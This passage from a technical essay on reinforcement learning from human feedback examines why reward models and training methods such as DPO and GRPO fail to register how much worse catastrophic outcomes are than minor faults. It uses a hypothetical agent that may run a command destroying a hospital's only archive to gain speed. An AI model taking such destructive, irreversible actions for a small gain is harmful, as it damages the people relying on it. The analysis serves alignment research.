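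This argument applies even to gambles if each gamble stays within one prompt. The managers' break-even probability fixes the ratio between losing the archive and saving time on the move, but not the ratio between losing the archive and sending a curt email. To fix that second ratio, someone has to compare a risk or a price on one prompt with a risk or a price on the other.

The theorem assumes that annotators always label the better answer as better, so it doesn't cover probabilistic choices that obey the Bradley–Terry model. If a single logistic curve with the same η applied to every prompt, the noise would provide a common unit. With η at 1, the developer preparing the demonstration would choose the destroyed archive in 27 percent of comparisons, while the developer with real records would effectively never choose it, so an algorithm could tell them apart. Whitfill and Slocum reject this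 solution because of the spelling example, the lack of repeated labels, and their own annotators' stated monetary values, which did not follow the logistic distribution.

The theorem also covers every conceivable developer, including some with strange priorities, and it doesn't limit how much worse the wrong choice is. An algorithm that usually chose well, and otherwise chose something only slightly worse, would still count as a failure.

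### How much value can be lost

Researchers in social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, measure this cost with a ratio called distortion. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, apply it to models trained on comparisons from people who disagree. The distortion of a training method is

best achievable average utility / average utility of the trained policy

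for whichever population makes the ratio largest. A perfect method has a distortion of 1. They assume that every person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, that each person chooses with Boltzmann noise of the same sharpness η, and that the number of people is unlimited.

If one person answered the same questions many times, their choice frequencies would reveal their utilities. But when many people each answer once, the learner gets only an average of their choices. For example, suppose that η = 10 and that for 1 person in 21, answer A is worth 1 and answer B is worth 0. For everyone else, A is worth 0 and B is worth 0.01. The minority almost always choose A, and the others choose B about 52.5 percent of the time. Overall, A wins half of the comparisons, just as it would if nobody had a preference, even though its average utility is five times that of B.

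The minority's preference is 100 times as strong, but each of their votes shifts the win rate only about 20 times as far, because the logistic curve flattens for large gaps. If there are many answers like B and only one like A, all of them tie and a method can find A only by luck. Gölz and colleagues prove from this example that, when each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

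(η/2) × (1 + exp(−η)) / (1 − exp(−η))

For RLHF without a KL penalty, they prove an upper bound equal to the square of that figure.

| η | How often people choose an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion that no method can avoid | Upper bound for RLHF without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lowest possible distortion. It replaces the single score with a game between two policies, each trained to produce answers that people prefer to the other's. It looks for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any other policy equally close to the starting model. Those other policies include the one with the highest average utility, which helps limit how far the chosen policy falls short of it.

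RLHF does much worse when it has to stay close to a starting model. In Gölz and colleagues' example, most comparisons involve a popular answer C that the starting model almost never gives. The reward model fits those comparisons well at the expense of the rare comparisons between A and B, the only answers the policy can realistically choose. A small minority who love B can then push its score above that of A, which the majority mildly prefer. At η = 10, a minority of about 1 in 6,400 is enough, and the policy gets about 1/640 of the average utility it could have had. The worst-case distortion grows exponentially with η. If the two answers in a comparison are not chosen independently, the distortion has no limit at any η.

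The assumption that utilities lie between 0 and 1 matters a great deal for catastrophes. If a catastrophe is a million times as large as an ordinary difference, fitting both into that range shrinks the ordinary difference to a millionth. For people to still choose the better option 73 percent of the time when the difference is ordinary, η would have to be a million, and the unavoidable distortion would be 500,000. The reassuring figures in the table apply only when the largest stakes are a few times the size of differences that people regularly misjudge.

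Distortion can also be low for a policy that causes disasters. On a scale where destroying the archive is worth 0 and a quick clean move is worth 1, a slow clean move is worth 0.999999. A policy that destroys one archive in 1,000 and otherwise works quickly and cleanly averages 0.999, so its distortion is only 1.001. Yet its average loss per job is 1,000 times the benefit of moving quickly rather than slowly. Because distortion is a ratio, it is sensitive to lost benefits when most outcomes are near zero, but not to rare catastrophes when most outcomes are near the top of the scale.

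If each person gives only one comparison, a population that is indifferent looks the same as one split evenly between people with strong opposing views. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys results showing that two linked comparisons from each person can be enough to identify the whole mixture of preferences in a population, under certain conditions on how people differ.

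Distortion can occur even without disagreement. Zhao and colleagues consider a labeller who compares any two answers without error, as often as the developer likes. They treat training as deciding which of a model's existing strategies to use for each request, and assume that the model can't tell some requests apart. If an agent can't tell which hospitals have a backup, the quick strategy could win 95 percent of error-free comparisons, no matter how disastrous it was for the other 5 percent of hospitals.

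For any starting model and any algorithm that uses only such labels, Zhao and colleagues prove that some goal exists for which the distortion grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. Adding Bradley–Terry noise doesn't necessarily help. If an answer's utility is its strength in the Bradley–Terry formula, rather than the logarithm of that strength, the worst-case distortion grows in proportion to the number of strategies. However, a few numerical judgments would keep the distortion below a fixed limit. The number needed grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies. Zhao and colleagues suggest that labellers could supply these judgments by flagging especially poor answers or by saying how strong some of their preferences are.

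### Where order is enough

Sun and colleagues use the term "order consistency" for the more modest aim of ranking any two answers in the same order as the true reward does. Because the true reward is hidden, they train the model to agree with annotators' labels, and assume that annotators are right more often when the gap between the two answers' true rewards is larger. Both the logistic and the Gaussian curves satisfy this assumption, so the developer doesn't have to choose between them.

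They prove that a reward model that agrees closely enough with noisy labels also agrees closely with the true order. For example, if the model agrees with 99.99 percent of labels, and annotators are right at least 99.5 percent of the time on 99 percent of pairs, then the model must order at least 94 percent of pairs correctly. Order consistency also permits simpler training. A developer can train an ordinary classifier to predict whether each answer won its comparison, then use its output as the score.

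This suits best-of-N sampling, in which a system generates N answers and returns the one with the highest score. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) even question whether a true numerical reward exists when people supply only comparisons. They judge a system by its win rate, the share of comparisons in which people prefer its answer to a reference answer. They prove that best-of-N is optimal by that standard if the reward model orders typical pairs accurately and the developer chooses N well.

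A win rate counts a destroyed archive as one loss, the same as a curt email. Sriraman and Block show that a small error rate on pairs doesn't guarantee a small loss in expected reward. A reward model that misorders one pair in 1,000 has the same error rate whether the misordered pairs involve typos or lost archives. Perfect order consistency would prevent both kinds of mistake, but an average over typical pairs gives no extra weight to those where a mistake would be catastrophic.

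Unanimous labels don't guarantee the right order either. If a reward model could give every answer its own score, Bradley–Terry training would always rank the unanimous favourite of two answers higher. But real reward models compute all their scores from shared parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model with a fixed set of features can then rank two answers the wrong way round, even if every annotator agrees about them and the dataset contains every comparison. Training minimises the total loss over all comparisons, so the best overall fit may misorder two answers if the features that distinguish them matter little elsewhere. If few other comparisons depend on whether a command deletes the only copy of something, the model could score destroying an archive above preserving it.

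## How large a gap can a finite dataset support?

If the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right and annotators err at the rates it predicts, a developer can measure a large reward gap only by counting rare mistakes. At a gap of 5, annotators would choose the worse answer about once in 150 comparisons. At 10, they would choose it about once in 22,000, and at 14 about once in 1.2 million. The logistic curve is so flat near 0 and 1 that very different gaps predict almost the same choices, an effect called saturation.

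Suppose a developer collects 1,000 comparisons between a muddled archive and a destroyed one. If the gap is 9, as in the learned scores, there is an 88 percent chance that all 1,000 annotators choose the muddled archive. If the gap is 14, the chance is 99.9 percent, and if it is 999,999, unanimity is practically certain. The developer should therefore expect a unanimous result in all three cases.

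### The cost of measuring one gap

Let n annotators compare the same two answers, and let P be the probability that the better one wins. The developer estimates P from the share of wins and converts it into a gap with log(P/(1 − P)). The share of wins has a standard error, or typical error, of √(P(1 − P)/n). A small error in P becomes an error in the gap about 1/(P(1 − P)) times as large, because that is the slope of the conversion. Multiplying the two gives

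standard error of the gap = 1 / √( n × P × (1 − P) )

Under the Bradley–Terry model, 1/(P(1 − P)) equals exp(gap) + 2 + exp(−gap). Solving for n gives the number of comparisons that a chosen precision requires:

n = ( exp(gap) + 2 + exp(−gap) ) / (standard error)²

Beyond the first few points, each extra point of gap multiplies the cost by about 2.7.

| True gap | How often the worse answer wins | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.5 |
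|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 3.7 | 20 |
| 5 | 1 in 150 | 600 |
| 10 | 1 in 22,000 | 88,000 |
| 14 | 1 in 1.2 million | 4.8 million |

With a standard error of 0.5, the 95 percent confidence interval extends about one point either side of the estimated gap. In the last three rows, the developer collects enough comparisons to expect about four mistakes. Sriraman and Block note the same obstacle, that the number of samples needed to fit Bradley–Terry scores in the usual way grows exponentially with the largest reward.

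These figures assume that annotators never press the wrong button by accident. If they did so once in 1,000 comparisons, the 4.8 million comparisons in the last row would contain about 4,800 such slips and four real mistakes. The estimated gap would be 6.9 instead of 14, and collecting more data would not correct it.

### When every annotator agrees

If the worse answer loses all n comparisons, the labels still rule out small gaps. If its true chance of winning were 3/n, it would lose all n with probability (1 − 3/n)^n, which is about exp(−3), or 5 percent. So with 95 percent confidence, its true chance of winning is below 3/n, and the gap is at least about log(n/3).

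A thousand unanimous labels set a lower limit of 5.8 on the gap, and a million set a lower limit of 12.7. A developer would need about 24,000 unanimous comparisons to rule out the learned score of −10 for the destroyed archive, which is 9 points below the muddled one. No number of unanimous labels would set an upper limit, since gaps of 20 and 1,000,000 both fit them almost perfectly. Most pairs get only one label, which gives a lower limit of −2.9, so the developer can't even be confident which answer is better.

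Reward models are trained to find the single gap that best fits the data, not a range of possible gaps, but no finite gap is the best fit for a unanimous pair. The loss on such a pair, log(1 + exp(−gap)), keeps falling as the gap grows and never reaches zero. In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that the loss is lowest when the gap equals the log-odds of people's actual preferences, which are infinite if everyone agrees. They assume that no pair is unanimous in their main guarantees and leave unanimous pairs to future work.

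In practice, something else stops the gap from growing, and it may just be the end of training. The slope of the loss shrinks roughly as exp(−gap), so each further point takes about 2.7 times as long as the one before. In the simplest case, where training adjusts the gap directly with a fixed learning rate, ten times as many steps add about 2.3 points.

Developers may also penalise large scores, which is a form of regularisation. For one unanimous pair with a penalty of (λ/2) × gap², training minimises

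log( 1 + exp(−gap) ) + (λ/2) × gap²

The minimum lies where the pull of the label equals the pull of the penalty:

1 / ( 1 + exp(gap) ) = λ × gap

| Strength of the penalty, λ | Fitted gap |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.4 |
| 0.001 | 5.2 |
| 0.0001 | 7.2 |
| 0.000001 | 11.4 |

This equation doesn't include the content of the answers, so at λ = 0.001 the fitted gap is 5.2 whether the worse answer contains a typo or causes a death. Applying a penalty of that strength to a single label is equivalent to assuming in advance that gaps follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of about 32. A gap of 1,000,000 would be more than 30,000 standard deviations from the mean.

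Real reward models share their weights among many pairs, so they can learn a larger gap for a common minor fault than for a rare catastrophe. Suppose a toy model has one weight for typos and another for deaths, and the penalty is half the square of each weight. It trains on 1,000 pairs in which one answer contains a typo and 10 in which one answer would lead to a death. Annotators always reject the answer with the typo or the death. Minimising the total loss plus the penalty gives a gap of 5.2 for the typo and 1.6 for the death, because more examples push the typo's weight up. Catastrophes are also rare in ordinary preference data, so their gaps may be limited in the same way.

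### What an infinite gap does to the policy

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) examines how the infinite gap affects the next stage of training. KL-regularised training multiplies the odds of the worse answer by exp(−gap/β), where β is the strength of the KL penalty. When the gap is infinite, this factor is zero for every β, so the policy never gives the worse answer.

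That would suit a hospital that never wants its archive destroyed, but it is a poor way to treat ordinary disagreements. Suppose 80 percent of people prefer one answer to another, which is a true reward gap of 1.4. Five annotators will all choose the more popular answer about a third of the time, and with only one annotator the labels are always unanimous. Fitting unanimous labels exactly would remove the less popular answer altogether.

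The danger is greatest for direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. In one experiment, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues gave DPO three possible answers and one comparison for each pair. One answer won both of its comparisons, and DPO converged on always giving that answer at every penalty strength they tried.

They argue that ordinary RLHF holds up better because its reward models underfit. The scores that fit unanimous labels best would be infinite, but regularisation keeps them finite, which keeps the policy near its starting point. If they are right, the finite gaps in a working reward model are due in large part to incomplete fitting. For DPO, *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (Nath, Jung and colleagues, 2024) describes early stopping and a lower learning rate as ad hoc remedies. A developer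 would normally choose such settings to improve typical answers, probably without noticing that they also affect how far a catastrophe scores below everything else.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose an alternative called identity preference optimization (IPO), which rewards an answer for its probability of winning instead of its log-odds of winning. Log-odds rise about as much when a win rate goes from 50 to 75 percent as when it goes from 99 to 99.7 percent, and they have no upper limit. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the KL penalty keeps its effect. The next table shows the difference when answer A always beats answer B and the starting model gives each half the time.

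| β | How often the DPO policy gives A | How often the IPO policy gives A |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 51% |
| 1 | 100% | 62% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 99.3% |

When IPO trains on recorded labels, its target for every pair is a rise of 1/(2β) in the log-odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one. At β = 0.1 the target is a rise of 5, which multiplies the odds by 148. The target is the same whether the two answers differ by a typo or by a death. IPO therefore prevents the overfitting by using a gap that the developer sets in advance, not one learned from the labels.

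*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a fixed rise may also be too small. If the starting model is 1,000 times as likely to issue a deleting command as a safe one, the deleting command is still about seven times as likely after a perfect fit to the IPO target at β = 0.1.

### Finding good answers without measuring bad ones

Saturation also affects how many comparisons it takes to train a good policy. R_max is the range of the true reward, from the worst answer to the best. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) calls exponential dependence on R_max an intrinsic feature of the Bradley–Terry model and finds it in every earlier guarantee. In its own guarantee, each extra point of R_max multiplies the number of comparisons by about 55, ignoring smaller factors.

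Chen and colleagues attribute the exponential to converting win probabilities into reward gaps. At a gap of 10, this conversion multiplies a small error in the predicted win rate by about 22,000. The problem is worst when an algorithm keeps comparing new answers with those of a weak starting model. If one new answer is 10 points better than the starting model's and another is 12 points better, they win 99.995 and 99.9994 percent of their comparisons, so the algorithm can hardly distinguish between them.

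Chen and colleagues' solution, SE-POPO, repeatedly replaces the weak opponent. The algorithm trains a policy against a fixed baseline while collecting new comparisons, with a bonus for answers that might beat the baseline. That policy then becomes the next baseline. While the baseline is still poor, each stage improves it by at least a constant amount, so about R_max stages bring it close to the best answers. There the logistic curve is steep, so comparisons are informative again. Under assumptions that include a simple linear form for preferences, they prove that the number of comparisons grows with the seventh power of R_max.

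Doubling the range therefore multiplies the number of comparisons required by 128, whereas it would square an exponential requirement. For a range of 1,000,000, the seventh power is 10^42. That is far smaller than exp(1,000,000), which has more than 434,000 digits, but 10^42 is still more comparisons than any developer could collect.

An experiment by Chen and colleagues with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model supports using a better baseline, although a reward model replaced human annotators. They ran DPO in rounds. When both answers in each pair came from the latest policy, the win rate against the starting model rose from 87.0 percent in the second round to 91.2 percent in the third. When one answer always came from the starting model, the win rate rose from 86.8 to 89.4 percent over the same rounds.

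The theorem limits how much worse the trained policy's answers can be than the best policy's, measured by average true reward. This shortfall depends on severity. If losing an archive lowers the true reward by 1,000,000 points, a policy with a shortfall of at most 1 can lose no more than about one archive in a million that the best policy would have saved.

But the algorithm does not estimate that penalty. The theorem sets the number of stages equal to R_max, so the developer must know the range, or a limit on it, before collecting any comparisons. Also, as the baseline improves and the policy learns to avoid the deleting command, later stages mostly compare good answers with slightly better ones. Those labels don't help determine whether a destroyed archive should get −10 or −1,000,000.

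When annotators clearly favour one answer, the best answer can be easier to pick even though the size of the reward gap is harder to estimate. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, prove that the loss from picking the highest-scoring answer shrinks faster when annotators clearly favour the best one. Their bound on errors in the scores themselves gets worse as the range of rewards widens and the curve relating reward gaps to preference probabilities flattens at its edges.

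Later work on how many comparisons are needed has not removed the difficulty of measuring gaps. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) direct new comparisons towards kinds of answer that earlier ones covered poorly. The margin of error they prove for an estimated gap still contains a factor that grows exponentially with the largest gap allowed.

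Other guarantees avoid the difficulty by assumption. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that all true rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the best answer beats the worst at most 73 percent of the time. If that scale must also fit the destroyed archive, as in the distortion results, the benefit of a quick move over a slow one shrinks to about a millionth of a point. Annotators would then prefer the quick move only 50.000025 percent of the time, and a developer would need about 16 trillion comparisons to detect the preference at two standard errors.

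### A ladder of intermediate outcomes

Saturation is a problem for direct comparisons between distant outcomes, and a developer could avoid it by measuring a large gap in short steps. Between a muddled archive and a destroyed one lie archives with one record missing, a hundred missing, and so on. If annotators compare only neighbouring outcomes, every comparison falls on the steep part of the curve, and the gaps add up:

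r(A) − r(C) = ( r(A) − r(B) ) + ( r(B) − r(C) )

When 75 percent of annotators choose the better of two neighbouring answers in a chain, the answers' scores differ by log 3, or 1.1 points. Thirteen such steps cover a gap of 14. To measure the total with a standard error of 0.5, a developer needs about 275 comparisons per step, or roughly 3,600 in all. Comparing the two ends directly would take 4.8 million. For a fixed standard error, the number of comparisons a chain needs grows with the square of the gap, because independent errors on different steps partly cancel. SE-POPO uses a similar chain to move towards the best answers, but never adds up the steps. To measure severity, a developer would have to build a chain downwards, with each answer slightly worse than the last.

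A gap of 1,000,000 needs about 910,000 rungs. At 100 comparisons per rung, that is 91 million labels, expensive but not absurd. Devising the rungs is much harder, because each outcome has to be worse than the one above it, yet close enough that a quarter of annotators prefer it. There may not be 910,000 such steps between a muddled archive and a destroyed one.

The developer could use bigger steps, doubling the harm each time from one record lost to two, then four, and so on. Twenty doublings reach about a million records. Suppose annotators discriminate equally well at every doubling and choose the smaller loss 75 percent of the time. The reward gap between losing one record and losing a million is then about 22 points. An agent that gains 1 point by working quickly would accept a risk of up to 1 in 23 of losing 22 points instead.

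With more discerning annotators, who agree 99 percent of the time on each doubling of harm, a millionfold harm would score higher, at about 92. The score would still rise with the logarithm of the harm, so going from 500,000 lost records to a million would add no more to it than going from one to two. This could happen even if annotators cared equally about every record, provided that their errors grew in proportion to the loss, which again raises the question of whether they do.

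Showing annotators the exact number of lost records would not help. Nearly everyone would choose the smaller loss in every comparison, even between 500,000 and 500,001 records. With unanimous choices, the fitted reward gap for each comparison would depend on the regularization penalty or on when training stopped. Comparisons between gambles would avoid this because the stated probabilities, rather than annotators' mistakes, would set the scale.

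The sum also depends on the Bradley–Terry model holding across the whole ladder. Wills and colleagues prove that scores can reproduce a set of preferences exactly only if the log-odds around every triangle of answers add up to zero, and that a larger network doesn't help when they don't. Two steps at 75 percent agreement should produce 90 percent agreement when the first and last answers are compared directly. If annotators agreed 95 percent of the time instead, the gap would be 2.2 points through the middle answer and 2.9 directly, so two ladders between the same outcomes could give different totals. Checking that thirteen steps add up to 14 points would take the millions of direct comparisons that the ladder avoids.

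If nobody compares the outcomes on either side of even one break in the ladder, the gap between the parts above and below it can grow without changing the fit. Luo and colleagues find, more generally, that their limit on score errors gets larger as the comparisons connect the answers more loosely. Ordinary preference data connect answers very loosely because each comparison involves two answers to the same prompt, so no chain of comparisons links a curt email to a destroyed archive. Within the hospital prompt, a dataset that contains only a muddled archive and a destroyed one has only one pair to compare, and annotators all agree on it.

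## What happens to severe outcomes in trained reward models and in reinforcement learning?

Public safety datasets cover catastrophes, but as text. The most detailed on severity is PKU-SafeRLHF, which has about 265,000 question-and-answer pairs from Peking University. Human annotators and AI together marked each pair as safe or unsafe and graded the unsafe ones as minor, moderate or severe (Ji, Hong et al., *PKU-SafeRLHF*, 2024). The next table summarizes the definitions of these grades and gives the shares published later (Ji, Hong et al., *PKU-SafeRLHF*, 2025).

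| Level | What it covers | Examples | Share of unsafe pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight discomfort or limited social impact | Swearing at someone | 13.5% |
| Moderate | Noticeable damage to individuals, including death | Hacking a small business; a serious assault | 72.5% |
| Severe | Harm to groups that takes national or international resources to repair | A virus that causes a pandemic; ethnic cleansing; the extinction of an animal population | 14% |

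Roughly half of the pairs are unsafe, so between 17,000 and 20,000 are labeled severe. Some of the outcomes with this label are irreversible.

The severe label covers a very wide range of harms, though, from a leak of millions of health records to a global pandemic. The moderate level includes both a killing and a company's use of unlicensed software. *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) treats the levels as numbers from 0 to 3 and keeps the average excess severity of the chosen answers below a limit. A limit of 0.10 permits one severe answer in every 30 prompts where a safe one was available, whether that answer concerns leaked records or a pandemic.

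Severity also varies mainly between prompts, because the researchers asked a language model to write sets of three questions ranging from minor to severe. Annotators compared two answers to the same question, so their choices don't show whether refusing to help cause a pandemic matters more than refusing to write an insult.

Other public datasets contain less information about severity. *BeaverTails*, an earlier collection of 333,963 labelled pairs and 361,903 comparisons, sorts harms by topic, and some extreme topics are rare. In *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) used 599 BeaverTails test examples that each break a single rule, of which 166 involve violence and three involve terrorism. For the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF, crowdworkers provoked a model into harmful answers and picked the more harmful one, according to *Multi-Objective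 Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026). *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which covers images as well as text, rates harmlessness from −3 to 3 and gives −3 to anything "extremely harmful" or worse.

### Harmful text and harmful actions

The harm in these datasets is only described in text. One example prompt in PKU-SafeRLHF is a request for instructions on making a deadly poison to kill a boss. Language models wrote 77.6 percent of the prompts, and fairly small models wrote the answers. The severity label describes the kind of event the exchange is about, but an answer from a 7-billion-parameter model might not help anyone cause such an event.

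Some newer scales are meant to measure how much an answer would contribute to harm. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) instructs an AI judge to rate the harm a response would enable, not the harm the user asked for, on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is "catastrophic". OpenAI's four-level scale, in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), combines the severity of the harm with its likelihood.

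An agent can destroy a hospital's archive without writing anything that looks harmful. The same delete command may be routine in one folder and disastrous in another. Training a reward model on dangerous instructions and insults therefore does little to teach it to give that command a low score. The recovery plans for computer agents described earlier do concern actions, but they don't include grades for the damage.

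*ManagerBench* (2025) tests language models on choices between meeting an operational goal and avoiding harm. Models avoided harm more often in scenarios that people rated as more severe, though many still did badly in the high-harm scenarios. The benchmark measures the behaviour of finished models, so it can't show whether this sensitivity to severity came from a reward model or from ordinary text.

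### How low do scores go?

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten open reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the reply. In a 2-billion-parameter model based on Google's Gemma 2, the best answer, "LOVE", scored 4.56 and the worst scored about −9.6. That gap of about 14 points corresponds to odds of more than a million to one. The −10 in the hospital example is close to the worst answer's score.

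Very different words have similar scores at the bottom of the range. "Massacres" scored −9.31, the same as a swear word, while "ransomware" scored −9.38 and "pathologist" −9.25. These scores measure how bad each word is as an answer to a cheerful question, so they don't prove that the model represents massacres and swearing as equally harmful. But Christian and colleagues found a similar pattern across the models, with finer distinctions among high-scoring tokens than among low-scoring ones. Finer distinctions among the low-scoring tokens would be more useful for representing catastrophes.

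Raw scores also differ greatly between models. *RewardBench* (2024) recorded the scores of 42 models on the same data. Models trained with DPO produced large negative numbers because their scores add up log-probabilities over the whole answer, so a score of −500 may only mean that the answer is long. Most ordinary reward models didn't have the ideal score distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Outside text, *RewardVerse* (2026) examined six reward models for video and found that most either squeezed their scores into a narrow band or shifted them away from human ratings.

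### Hard limits and narrow ranges

Some reward models have a hard limit on their scores. Jiang and colleagues' model, for example, is designed to output a safety score between 0 and 1. If one answer scores 0.001, another can score at most 0.001 lower, however much worse it is. Training on more severe examples could not change that. Ratings from 1 to 5 have the same problem.

An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model has no such limit built in. As Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) set out in *When Distance Distracts*, its score is

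r = w · h + b

where h is a list of numbers with which the network represents the prompt and answer, and w and b are weights that it learns. A narrow range therefore results from the data and from training choices such as regularisation.

Once training ends, however, the weights are fixed. Most language models also keep the length of h within fixed bounds, so the score cannot fall below b minus the length of w times the greatest possible length of h. If training produced weights suited to scores around 10, an unprecedented catastrophe will not make the same network output −1,000,000.

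Developers sometimes narrow the range of reward scores on purpose. Xie and colleagues tested a regulariser that suppresses extreme scores, and average accuracy on RewardBench was 72.23 percent with it and 72.25 percent without it. Because RewardBench tests only ranking, a developer who looked only at accuracy would miss any loss of magnitude.

Their main finding concerns which pairs end up with large gaps. If training changes only the final layer, one step on a pair widens its gap by

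learning rate × (1 − P) × distance²

where P is the probability that the model already gives to the annotator's choice, and the distance is between the two answers' values of h. Severity affects this growth only if it makes the network represent the answers differently. In RewardBench, safety pairs are far apart, often because one answer refuses and the other complies. Reasoning pairs are the closest together, since a correct solution and a wrong one may differ by a single step.

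The network probably represents a refusal and a harmful answer very differently, whether the request is for an insult or a nerve agent, so training would quickly produce a large reward gap in both cases. Two commands that differ only in the name of the folder they delete may have almost identical representations, even if one folder holds the only copy of a hospital's records. Xie and colleagues didn't test such commands, but their analysis predicts that training would separate the two rewards slowly.

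Weighting each pair by the inverse of its distance corrects the imbalance. With one base model, accuracy on reasoning rose from 75.4 to 80.7 percent, while accuracy on safety stayed at 78.0 percent. The weighting should help a reward model detect the fatal folder name, but it adds no information about how much the folder matters.

### Do scores follow severity?

On average, scores can follow human ratings quite well. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta had three annotators rate each answer on a seven-point scale and reported that its reward models were well calibrated with these ratings on both helpfulness and safety. Ji and colleagues report a similar match between human safety grades and their cost model, which scores harm separately. Both comparisons use scales with few steps and no defined distance between steps, so they test whether scores rise in the right order but not whether they rise by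 the right amount.

In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) froze each reward model and trained a simple classifier to predict an answer's harm level from the model's internal representation. Their harder test used PKU-SafeRLHF's labels but merged moderate and severe harm, which left three classes: harmless, minorly harmful and harmful. One reward model based on Llama 3.1 reached 87.3 percent, while another, UltraRM-13B, reached only 48.0 percent. Llama-2-13B-Chat, a baseline chatbot not trained as a reward model, reached 73.1 percent, so preference training doesn't reliably make information about harm easier to find. Because of the merged labels, the test cannot show whether any model distinguishes an assault from a pandemic. Even where a classifier can find the information, the reward model's score may not depend on it.

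Ji and colleagues kept the severe level separate when they trained a moderation model to flag harmful exchanges. The model classified severity with 85 percent accuracy overall but identified only 64 percent of severe cases. They trained it on explicit severity labels, which ordinary preference data lack.

Jiang and colleagues' tests come closest to measuring whether a reward model itself orders violations by severity. Their model takes a safety policy as input along with the conversation, so the same answer can score differently under different policies. To build training pairs, the researchers have a language model list kinds of violation within a category, such as severed body parts within violence, sort them by severity, and write policies that ban more or fewer of them. They keep two policies as a pair only if answers that violate the more lenient one reliably violate the stricter one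 too. The reward model should give an answer a lower score under the stricter policy.

| Test set | What the model must order | Jiang and colleagues' model | Best of three existing models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based on BeaverTails | One answer under two guidelines | 78.2% | 65.1% |
| Based on WildGuardMix | One answer under two guidelines | 64.8% | 59.8% |
| Safe-RLHF | Two answers, one safer than the other | 76.3% | 64.2% |

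Random guessing would score 50 percent. All three tests measure the order of the scores, not the size of the gaps between them, and two of them vary the strictness of the rule while keeping the harm the same. A model could order every pair correctly and still score a pandemic only a hundredth of a point below an insult. Jiang and colleagues also caution that they wanted to check whether the model had learned the ordering it was taught, not whether it would generalise to pairs made in another way.

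They also tried requiring a minimum gap between the two scores. In a smaller model, raising the required gap from 0 to 1 lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.89 to 0.76 on a test with unfamiliar policies. Their explanation is that the pairs show which guideline is stricter but not by how much, so a fixed gap distorts the scores.

The model's average scores by topic don't follow severity either. When the policy forbade the content, privacy violations averaged −2.02, violence −1.38 and terrorism +0.17, so the model scored terrorism as the least bad. There were only three terrorism examples, so this could easily be chance. But the model learns to predict whether an answer breaks a rule, and a flagrant privacy violation may well be easier to recognise as a breach than a vague endorsement of terrorism.

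Standard benchmarks wouldn't reveal the problem. *RewardBench 2* (2025) mostly checks whether the reward model picks the one correct answer out of four. Its "Ties" subset also looks at score gaps, but only to see whether correct answers differ less from each other than from incorrect ones. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) criticizes ranking accuracy for treating every wrong ranking as equally harmful, and proposes "harm-aware" alternatives. But these consider harm to the policy's training, so a mistake about a destroyed archive gets extra weight only if it would disrupt that training.

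### Clipping and normalisation

Even if a reward model scored the destroyed archive at −1,000,000, the policy might learn almost nothing from the size of that number, because training algorithms often alter scores before using them.

The simplest alteration is clipping, which replaces every score below a floor with the floor. With a floor of −5, scores of −10 and −1,000,000 both become −5. Reward shaping is the broader term for transforming the score, for example with a logistic function that squeezes it between 0 and 1. Whitening subtracts the average score of a batch of answers and divides by the batch's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are.

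Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, does something similar for each prompt separately. As *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* describes, the policy writes a group of answers to one prompt, and each answer gets an advantage:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

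Suppose a group has eight answers, of which seven score 0 and one scores −L. The average is −L/8, so the bad answer is 7L/8 below it and each of the others is L/8 above it. The standard deviation is

√( ( 7 × (L/8)² + (7L/8)² ) / 8 ) = L × √7 / 8

Dividing by the standard deviation cancels L, so the result is the same for a loss of 1 and a loss of 1,000,000. The bad answer gets −√7, or −2.65, and each of the others gets +0.38. In a group of N answers, a single bad one gets −√(N − 1). Some software divides by seven instead of eight when it computes the standard deviation, which changes −2.65 to −2.47 but still cancels L.

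A curt email among seven polite ones therefore gets the same advantage, −2.65, as a destroyed archive among seven intact ones. Whitfill and Slocum's theorem requires all prompts to share one unit of reward, but GRPO scales rewards separately for each prompt, so the policy could not learn from even a perfect reward model that one prompt matters more than another.

In a mixed group, an accurate score for the catastrophe can make things worse. Suppose three of the eight attempts to move the hospital's records are quick and clean, three are slow and clean, one leaves the records disorganized, and one destroys the archive.

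| Outcome | Advantage if destruction scores −10 | Advantage if destruction scores −1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Quick and clean | +0.58 | +0.38 |
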